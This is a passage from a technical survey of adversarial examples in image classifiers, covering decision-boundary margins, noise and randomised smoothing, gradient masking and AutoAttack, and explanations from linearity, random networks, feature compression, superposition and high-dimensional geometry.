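| Eight convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | Mean of 1.5/255 in L-infinity and 0.21 in L2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in L-infinity for every correctly classified test picture |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | Mean L2 distance of 0.19% of the picture's length |
| ResNet-50, vegetable seeds | Root-mean-square change of 1.1/255 to 1.8/255 for 90% of pictures |
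| CLIP encoder with added classifier, vegetable seeds | Root-mean-square change of 0.1/255 to 0.3/255 for 90% of pictures |

The ranges in the last two rows cover four image resolutions. The CLIP classifier needed the smallest perturbations, so pretraining on a huge and varied collection of pictures did not prevent small margins. Saving the perturbed picture as an ordinary image file would undo most of these perturbations, because such files round colour values to whole steps of 1/255. A change must reach about half a step to survive rounding, and a root-mean-square change of 0.1 steps can do so in fewer than 5% of the values. An attacker who has to submit a file would therefore need a larger perturbation.

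### Distance depends on direction

A small margin means that the boundary is close in at least one direction. It can be far away in most others. If the boundary near a picture is flat, then the distance to it along a direction at an angle θ to the shortest route is

distance = margin / cos θ.

In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in size, so a picture with a margin of 0.21 is about 12 from the boundary in a typical random direction. Half of all directions have a negative cosine with the shortest path to the boundary, so they lead away from it.

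In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the distance to the boundary in chosen sets of directions by restricting DeepFool to them. They first used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. Their network classified every test point correctly. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the attack could combine the other 99 freely. It was 27.9 when the attack was limited to three random directions, and 102 when those three were also perpendicular to the informative one.

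Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues sorted directions by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies make up broad patches of light and colour and high frequencies make up fine detail. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and much further in high-frequency ones. A network for MNIST showed the same pattern, while the distances for CIFAR-10 were more even across frequencies.

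To test whether the architecture of the networks caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks on the result. The swap makes the pictures unrecognisable to a person but keeps all their information. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances largely swapped as well. When the researchers removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the boundary moved much further away in the high-frequency directions. The directions in which a boundary is close therefore depend heavily on the training data.

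### Random noise

Because so few directions lead straight to the boundary, random noise is a poor way to look for it. The flat case shows how poor. Suppose that noise adds an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ to each colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The classifier errs when it exceeds the margin. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this to turn an error rate μ into a distance:

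margin = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% this value is −2.33, so if σ is 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away.

The noise is far longer than that, typically σ√n, because its length adds up over all n dimensions. For CIFAR-10, this is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A classifier can thus correctly classify an image under 99% of noise perturbations of length 5.5 and still have an error at a distance of 0.23, about 24 times closer. In three dimensions, the noise would typically have a length of only 0.17, too short to reach the boundary.

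Ford and colleagues found that the formula for a flat boundary also describes real boundaries well, even though they are not flat. For each test picture, they looked for the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD found. For most pictures, the relation between the two was close to what the formula predicts, in networks for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" when σ was 0.08. The formula puts the boundary with "miniature poodle" at a distance of about 0.25, and PGD found it at 0.19. An attack that could choose any wrong class found a much closer error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024.

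Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples can be explained without a strange decision boundary, because they lie about where one would expect given networks' errors on noisy inputs. This links the two weaknesses but doesn't explain why networks make those errors.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested how often random noise pushes a picture across a boundary that an attack can cross. They trained separate small networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a median test accuracy of 95.80%. A gradient-based attack worked on about 90% of test pictures. For each of these vulnerable pictures, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the successful attack's length. When the radius was twice that length, at least one draw caused an error for 0.17% of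 the vulnerable pictures. The share rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. On ImageNet, which has far more dimensions, noise up to ten times as long as the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on only 2.5% of vulnerable pictures.

The 40.57% is higher than a flat boundary would give. In 3,072 dimensions, the radius would have to be about 17 times the margin for one draw in 2,000 to cross a flat boundary. Either the true margins were smaller than the ones the attack found, or the boundaries curve around the pictures, or both.

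Training with noise also has a limited effect. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the boundary farther away on average, but less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly reduced the share of CIFAR-10 pictures whose classification an attack could change, and that it greatly reduced accuracy. These results are compatible because a margin can grow and still be small enough for an attack to cross.

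Noise can still produce a certificate if it becomes part of the classifier. In randomised smoothing, the network classifies many noisy copies of a picture and the most common answer wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the correct class gets a share p > 1/2 of the votes, no L2 perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the outcome. This is Ford and colleagues' formula again, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote. With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, the certified distance is 0.23. The certificate applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may err at a much smaller distance. In practice, p is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

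### Why a failed attack proves little

Without a certificate, the evidence for a wide margin is that attacks have failed, and an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the boundary. The simplest is the scale of the scores. Multiplying them all by a large number doesn't move the boundaries, but it can make the computer round the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, which stalls PGD.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences whose design causes gradient masking. Some contain a step that has no useful slope. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture, so that a tiny change to the input usually has no effect. Athalye and colleagues got round this by running the defence as normal to compute the scores, but computing the slopes as if rounding left the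 picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps.

Other defences transform the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. An attacker can instead average the gradients over many runs. Still others put the picture through a long repeated calculation, for example to replace it with the most similar natural-looking picture, and the gradients shrink to nothing or grow enormous along the way. To attack these defences, Athalye and colleagues searched only among pictures that the calculation would leave unchanged, using a formula that generates such pictures and has usable gradients.

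"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested new attacks on nine defences from ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely, leaving them with 0% to 9% accuracy, and one partially, leaving it with 55% on MNIST. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

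Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps
- an attack without access to gradients does better than one with access
- random sampling finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses
- a larger budget does not help the attacker
- an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero.

None of these can happen if the attack is working properly, except by bad luck. Some researchers later treated the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list does not cover every case of obfuscation, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still owe its apparent robustness to misleading gradients. They are mainly concerned with defences that inject noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues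 had themselves said that the signs might not catch everything.

### A defence that fell from 31.4% to 0%

A defence that Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020 shows how wrong such an estimate can be. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a new loss instead of cross-entropy, without adversarial training, and it reached 93.52% accuracy on ordinary images. They reported 31.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 using PGD on the new loss, and said that PGD on cross-entropy was much less effective against the network.

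When Croce and Hein repeated the cross-entropy attack, the network kept 90.2% accuracy. After they divided all the network's scores by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%. Increasing the step size from a tenth of the budget to half reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3%. It needed no rescaling because it divides the score gap by the gap's slope, which cancels any common factor. A combination of several attacks reduced accuracy to zero.

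The boundary was within 8/255 of every correctly classified test picture, although one standard attack had seemed to show that it was further away for nine pictures in ten. A version of the defence that included adversarial training did much better, although its robust accuracy still fell from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack was the combination of attacks that reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Croce and Hein published it in 2020 so that testing would depend less on the tester's choices. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and addressed both problems.

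Auto-PGD, an improved version of projected gradient descent (PGD), starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which let it explore the whole ball of allowed perturbations. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if its best result has stopped improving. Each step also keeps some of the previous step's direction. The user chooses only the number of steps.

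To deal with the scale of the scores, Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio:

loss = −(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the correct class has a score of 6 and the next two have 4 and 1, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 1,000 gives −2,000/5,000, which is also −0.4. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong.

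AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. It also runs a targeted version of FAB and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack makes random changes to the picture, keeps those that help the attack, and builds on them. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Using several attacks matters because different defences stop different attacks. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.28% accuracy on ordinary pictures and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no errors, but the better of the two Auto-PGD attacks lowered its accuracy to 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%.

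Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, without adjusting it to any of them. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which came from PGD with 180 restarts.

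### The current standard

AutoAttack is still the usual test of adversarial robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, ranks entries by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. Salvatore and colleagues (2026) also used AutoAttack on networks from the leaderboard, including one with a robust accuracy of 71.07%. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists the best known estimate for each defence alongside the AutoAttack result, which allows for attacks that do better than AutoAttack.

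Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. A defence with random or non-differentiable parts also needs an attack designed for it, like those of Athalye and colleagues. For random defences, Croce and Hein changed AutoAttack to average 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, whose perturbations end so close to the boundary that a little randomness can undo them. In seven of nine tests of these defences, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure.

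## The view that many small effects add up inside the network

Attacks and certificates measure how close the boundary is, but they don't explain why training puts it there. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that is still among the best known, which is that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Others had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. In a linear model, each input value adds a separate amount to the score. An attacker can therefore make tiny changes to thousands of values that all push the score in the same direction.

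### Thousands of aligned changes

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,072 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01, and gives a correctly classified picture a score of 0.5. The classifier errs when the score is negative. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 8/255 lowers those with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96, from 0.5 to −0.46.

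If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the effects would cancel. The typical shift in the score would be √3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017, and the classifier would rarely make a mistake. The L-infinity margin is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.5/30.72, or about 4/255.

In general, with n input values and an average weight of size m, the attacker can shift the score by

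ε · m · n.

The L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε however many input values there are, but its effect grows with their number, n. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to accidental steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures, because a pattern too faint to see can outweigh everything visible if it lines up with the weights. They also point out that there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to differences smaller than 1/255, which many image files discard. A linear score still changes in proportion to such differences, so one that is a hundred times smaller has an effect a hundred times smaller, not zero.

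Neural networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, such as ReLU units, because this makes them easier to train. Older networks used units with an S-shaped response, which engineers tuned to stay in the nearly straight middle of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM, which treats the network as linear, as evidence for their view. They also plotted a network's ten scores for one digit as they moved the digit further along the FGSM direction. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few kinks, and the network gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples are scattered among ordinary inputs like rational numbers on a line.

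For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a much less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units each respond only to inputs near a particular point. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a standard network. Its average confidence on ordinary digits was 60.6%. So the RBF network also had small margins, at least by this measure, and its advantage was mainly that it had low confidence when it was wrong. It also generalised poorly. They tried several deeper models with similar units, and every one that resisted perturbations had a high error rate even on its training data. They concluded that there is a tension between making networks easy to train and making them robust.

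### Linear does not mean fragile

The sum ε·m·n grows with the number of inputs, but the score may grow as well. Suppose the 3,072 weights are the same as before, and every value in a picture is 0.1 away from mid-grey in the direction of its weight's sign. With a boundary at mid-grey, the score is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 3.07. The margin is then 0.1, or about 25/255, and it would still be 0.1 if the picture had a million values. In the first example the margin was small because the contributions of the picture's values mostly cancelled out, leaving a score of only 0.5. The argument from aligned changes therefore also has to assume that the score grows more slowly with the number of inputs than the attacker's total does.

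The contrast between aligned and random changes can't supply this premise either. In both examples, an aligned perturbation shifts the score about 55 (√3,072) times as far as a typical random one, although one margin is six times as wide as the other. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that almost every classifier, even the best possible one, withstands far larger random perturbations than worst-case ones, so that difference can't explain why neural networks in particular do badly. Tanay and Griffin disputed the linear explanation in 2016 and proposed "boundary tilting" instead, in which the boundary lies at a slant to the data.

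If the linear account were strictly true, a straight line from a picture to its perturbed version would stay within one of a ReLU network's linear regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every point where a line between two pictures passes from one region into another. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to lines from test pictures to versions that FGSM had perturbed successfully, and found that the lines crossed many regions. In one set of networks with standard training, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

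Crossing into a new region would matter little if the slopes there were nearly the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at each original picture with the gradients along the way. They found an average difference of more than 250%, which refutes the strict version of the account. A looser version is still possible, in which many aligned effects add up to an error even though some of them change along the way, because FGSM had fooled the network in all these cases despite using a gradient that soon became inaccurate.

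In the same experiments, networks trained to be robust, either with PGD or with a method called DiffAI that trains on guaranteed bounds, had up to five times fewer regions along the lines. The robust networks were therefore more linear, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer regions make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer regions, or something else causes both.

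The margin formula partly resolves the puzzle, because it depends on how steep the scores are, not how linear they are. A perfectly linear score with gentle slopes has a wider margin than a highly nonlinear score with steep slopes.

### Steep slopes before training begins

One reason to expect steep slopes is the way training starts. Engineers usually begin with random weights and scale them so that a unit's output has about the same size however many inputs it has. A unit with d inputs then gets weights of about 1/√d. The sum of their absolute values, which is the most that the unit's output can change per unit of L-infinity budget, is about

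d × 1/√d = √d.

This is about 55 for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, and about 388 for one of 224 by 224 pixels. The same budget per colour value therefore moves the output seven times as far in the larger picture, while the size of the output stays the same. This supplies the missing premise, at least for random weights.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved in 2019 that many standard network architectures behave like this single unit at the start of training, with the L1 norm of the gradient growing as √d. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after training, though stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage steep or complicated solutions) weakened it.

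The same effect appears when distance is measured in the L2 norm. The weights have an L2 norm of about 1 and the typical output is also about 1, so a typical input is about 1 away from the boundary. The length of that input grows as √d, so the distance to the boundary is about 1/√d of the input's length.

Several groups have proved versions of this for whole networks with random weights, where an adversarial example is a nearby input that changes the sign of the network's output. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) summarizes this work. Daniely and Shacham first proved that such inputs exist for ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is narrower than the one before, and that following the gradient in small steps finds them. Bubeck and colleagues (2021), and then Bartlett and colleagues, nearly removed the condition on the widths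 and showed that a single gradient step is enough. Montanari and Wu then removed the condition entirely. In all these results, the perturbation is about 1/√d times as long as the input.

Daniely extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. The proof for units with a symmetric response, where reversing the input reverses the output, takes three steps:

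1. The usual random weights have no preferred direction. If we rotate the input, every possible output is exactly as likely as before, so the original input is no different from a randomly rotated copy.
2. Reversing the input reverses the output's sign. So half of all rotated copies have a positive output and half a negative one (setting aside outputs of exactly zero).
3. In many dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any set that covers half of it. The input is therefore very likely to be close to a copy with the opposite sign.

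For a network whose first layer connects every unit to the whole picture, d is the number of input values. With 3,072 values, Daniely's formula gives a probability of at least 95% that a perturbation of about 20% of the picture's length changes the output's sign. That is a large perturbation, but the bound on its size shrinks as 1/√d. In a convolutional network, d is only the number of channels at each position. A colour photograph has three, which is too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. The proof also gives no method for finding the perturbation.

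Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, worked out the steepest rate at which the output of a random ReLU network can change anywhere. They scale the weights differently, so that the typical output grows as √d. In L-infinity the steepest rate then grows in proportion to d, which is again √d times as fast as the output. For networks without bias terms (constants added at each unit), the rate grows with the number of hidden layers L only as √(1 + ln L), so a network with a hundred hidden layers is about 2.4 times as steep as a network with one. In these networks, a perturbation has its effect because small changes add up over many inputs, and hardly at all because successive layers amplify it. The result requires extremely wide layers. Ignoring an unknown constant, a network with ten hidden layers and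 3,072 inputs would need about ten billion units in each layer.

Small margins can arise without any learning. A random, untrained network has a boundary close to almost every input, though it can't have overfitted its data or picked up misleading patterns. The distances are also realistic in size. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, 1/√d is 0.26%, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a mean distance of 0.19% of the picture's length for GoogLeNet. This similarity may be a coincidence, because the theorems determine how the distance changes with d but not its exact size.

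But a random network's answers are arbitrary, so it is no surprise that they change easily. The puzzle is why a network's answers remain so easy to change after it has learned to get them right. Adversarial training also starts from random weights but produces wider margins, so the initial weights don't determine where the boundary ends up. At most, they give training a bad starting point that the standard loss does little to correct. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained networks to future work.

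### Feature compression

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Gao and colleagues ask how wide a classifier's margins could be. They compare the network with a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest known example, and they treat that classifier as the best possible one.

Their simplest case has d examples in d dimensions, each in its own class, with every coordinate drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Any two examples are then about √(2d) apart. To fool the nearest-example classifier, an attacker has to move an example half that distance, or about 39 when d is 3,072.

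The network in the theorem is linear and outputs exactly 1 for an example's own class and exactly 0 for every other class. The score for class A must therefore be 0 on the other d − 1 examples, so its weights must be perpendicular to all of them, and in d dimensions only one line satisfies this. Class A's own example is about √d long, but its component along that line is typically only about 1, because a random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions. An attacker can cancel this component with a change of about 1, which brings the score to 0. Making another class win also takes a change whose size doesn't depend on d. The nearest-example classifier tolerates larger perturbations as d grows, so the network's robustness falls to about 1/√d of the best achievable, or about 1/55 for 3,072 inputs.

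Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. The examples differ from each other in every direction, but the network's decision uses only a small part of that evidence, and an attacker has to change only the part in use. They also express it as an angle. Let θ be the angle between the gradient of the score difference and the straight line from an input to the nearest example of another class. If the boundary is flat and crosses this line halfway, then

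margin = cos θ × half the distance to that example.

The margin is widest when the gradient points straight at the other example. When cos θ is 0.1, the margin is only a tenth of that width. Gao and colleagues therefore blame the gradient's direction more than its size, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had stressed.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions and depends heavily on the requirement that outputs be exactly 0 or 1. On the same data, a linear classifier could use each example as the weights for its class. It would give an example a score of about d for its own class and far less for the others, and its margins would be nearly as wide as those of the nearest-example classifier. The margins in the theorem are therefore small because the network must give exactly 0 for every wrong class, and not because linearity or the data force them to be. Cross-entropy loss doesn't require this,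 since it depends only on differences between scores. Gao and colleagues extend the result to deeper linear networks and to a two-class problem with 2^d examples. For nonlinear networks, their 1/√d result holds only in a small neighbourhood where the scores are almost linear, and it assumes that the gradients point in random directions.

They defend the assumptions by showing that trained networks behave as predicted. In one experiment they trained 50 small linear networks on 12-dimensional data with cross-entropy loss. Twenty learned every training example, and in 18 of these the weights pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction. The predicted robustness of these 18 averaged 0.33 of the best achievable, and the measured value was 0.36.

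The evidence from photographs is weaker. Gao and colleagues took four ImageNet pictures of English springer spaniels and perturbed each until a large network labelled it "Afghan hound". The length of each perturbation was 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound picture, and the theory had predicted 3% to 8%. But the four perturbations were almost equally long, between 5.80 and 5.87, while the predicted lengths ranged from 2.8 to 7.6. The similar lengths may reflect the attack's settings more than the distance to the boundary. Half the distance between two photographs is also a doubtful standard, because the midpoint is a blend of two dogs and no one has shown that an accurate classifier could keep the original label all the way to that point.

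### Superposition

Superposition concerns how a network stores what it has detected. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature, such as the presence of fur or the use of French, corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If v_i is the direction of feature i and a_i is how strongly the feature is active, the layer's output is

h = Σ a_i v_i.

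Later layers can read off feature j by projecting h onto v_j. For directions of length 1, this gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. If it stores 100 features, the directions have to overlap, and even the most even arrangement has a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.2.

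A network can tolerate this overlap on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive at any one time, so the sum has few terms. Units can also have a threshold that removes small false readings. An attacker can defeat both protections by activating many features faintly. If 99 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2 or −0.2, and the attacker changes each by 0.02 with the matching sign, the false reading of the target feature is 99 × 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.4. This sum has the same form as the linear classifier's, with features in place of colour values.

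Elhage and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in small artificial networks in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work using networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. A network represents more features when they are rarer in the data, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was active, from 10% to 100% of the time, across 30 networks. They then perturbed the inputs by 10% of the average input length and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

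Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, with one clear exception. Vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect. When they trained the networks on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs, the networks packed in fewer features and became more robust. In one pair they compared in detail, the network without adversarial training had about twice as much interference. Some networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter as well as their number. All of these networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so they have no decision boundary, and vulnerability here means an increase in reconstruction error.

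Gorton and Lewis also studied a real classifier, the image network ResNet18, in versions that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations of different sizes. No one can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the outputs of robust networks may be easier to rebuild because they vary in fewer ways. PGD increased the number of active features in the last stage of the network to 2.8 times the usual number, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once, but FGSM hardly changed it.

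These results suggest that making ResNet18 robust reduces superposition, but not that reducing superposition would make it robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no method exists for controlling superposition in real networks, so they can't say how much it contributes to adversarial vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used artificial networks that classify inputs. Each input contains one or more numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. This rule gives the true class even after a perturbation, and an attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true class. The networks are linear and compress the evidence for k classes into m dimensions, with m smaller than k, before computing k scores.

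The best L2 perturbation for turning class j into class k changes each input in proportion to

v_i · (w_k − w_j),

where v_i is the direction in which the network stores evidence for the input's own class i, and w_k and w_j are the directions from which it reads the two scores. If all the classes had perpendicular directions, only the inputs for j and k would change. With superposition, evidence for unrelated classes also affects the outcome, and the attacker can exploit it. PGD found perturbations very close to the predicted ones. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, against 0.00 for random directions.

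This match is weak evidence for the role of superposition. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and L2 PGD follows gradients, so the two would be close with or without superposition. The control experiments are stronger evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes. When they forced one class to keep a direction perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

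They then trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches, and put a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score up or down, and compared this with a prediction based only on the overlaps between the class directions. In one case, a perturbation that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", in line with the overlaps. The correlations leave out the original and target classes, which would match almost automatically. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

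| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The prediction works best for a network that misclassifies 40% of images and explains little about the most accurate network. The correlation also describes which scores a perturbation changes, not how far an image is from the decision boundary. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has ten classes and often hundreds of dimensions in the layer before its final scores, so its class directions don't have to overlap.

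Stevinson and colleagues reply that networks may not use all their dimensions. They trained transformers that had no narrow layer and 384-dimensional outputs before the class scores, and varied the weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero during training. With weak weight decay, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in these outputs, and the correlation was 0.14. With the strongest, 6 dimensions were enough, and the correlation was 0.79. Features can therefore overlap without a narrow layer, but in this experiment the overlap had much effect on the attacks only when weight decay was heavy. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, but measuring that would require a reliable way to find those features.

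Similar overlaps in separately trained networks may also help explain why attacks transfer between them. But Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and they expect it to matter most in networks that are short of capacity. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s shows that it isn't necessary, because FGSM fooled that classifier almost every time even though it has one score and no hidden layer in which to pack features.

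## The view that high-dimensional space makes small margins unavoidable

The explanations so far place the cause in the network's weights or in how it stores features. Another group of results traces small margins to the high-dimensional space of images. These results hold for every classifier, whatever its design or training, because they depend only on how much of the space each class's region fills. In thousands of dimensions, two regions of reasonable size are almost bound to be close to each other almost everywhere.

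### Concentration of measure

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the southern half and a band reaching 0.1 north of the equator together cover 55% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the same two regions cover all but about one 70-millionth of it. The squared coordinates of a point on this sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in size. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so a height of 0.1 is more than five times the typical size.

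The shape of the set hardly matters, because the isoperimetric inequality shows that no set covering half of the sphere has fewer points near it than a half-sphere does. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that holds a substantial fraction of the volume. The last step of Daniely's proof about random networks uses the same fact.

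Much smaller sets are also close to almost every point on the sphere. A polar cap that covers only 1% of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.018, or about 0.042, above the equator. Most points are near the equator, so they are only about 0.042 from the cap.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where the true class of every input is known. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which one. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after each step, so the true class never changes. The attack found errors at a mean distance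 of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier with an error rate μ on the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

This is Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary, with noise of size 1/√n. For an error rate of one in ten million and 500 dimensions, it gives a distance of 0.23, so the network's errors were not much closer than they had to be. The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the errors were nearly as far away as the formula allows.

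The theorem explains why any errors must be close, but not why errors exist. One of the three designs computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates, and it makes no errors if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned such weights and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of the 500 weights were outside the range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the effects of these weights average out, but an attacker can turn the point towards a direction whose weight is outside the range.

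For real images, the limit is much looser. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at a mean L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of digits had errors at a mean distance of only 1.3. A classifier with a similar error rate could therefore, as far as geometry is concerned, have errors about five times as far away.

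### Changing a prediction and reaching an error

The theorem about spheres concerns the distance to a true error, while other theorems concern the distance to a point where the prediction changes, which need not be an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions of these two terms by what they compare the prediction on the perturbed input with: the classifier's original prediction, the true class of the original input, or the true class of the perturbed input. All three definitions agree if the classifier was right on the original input and the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged.

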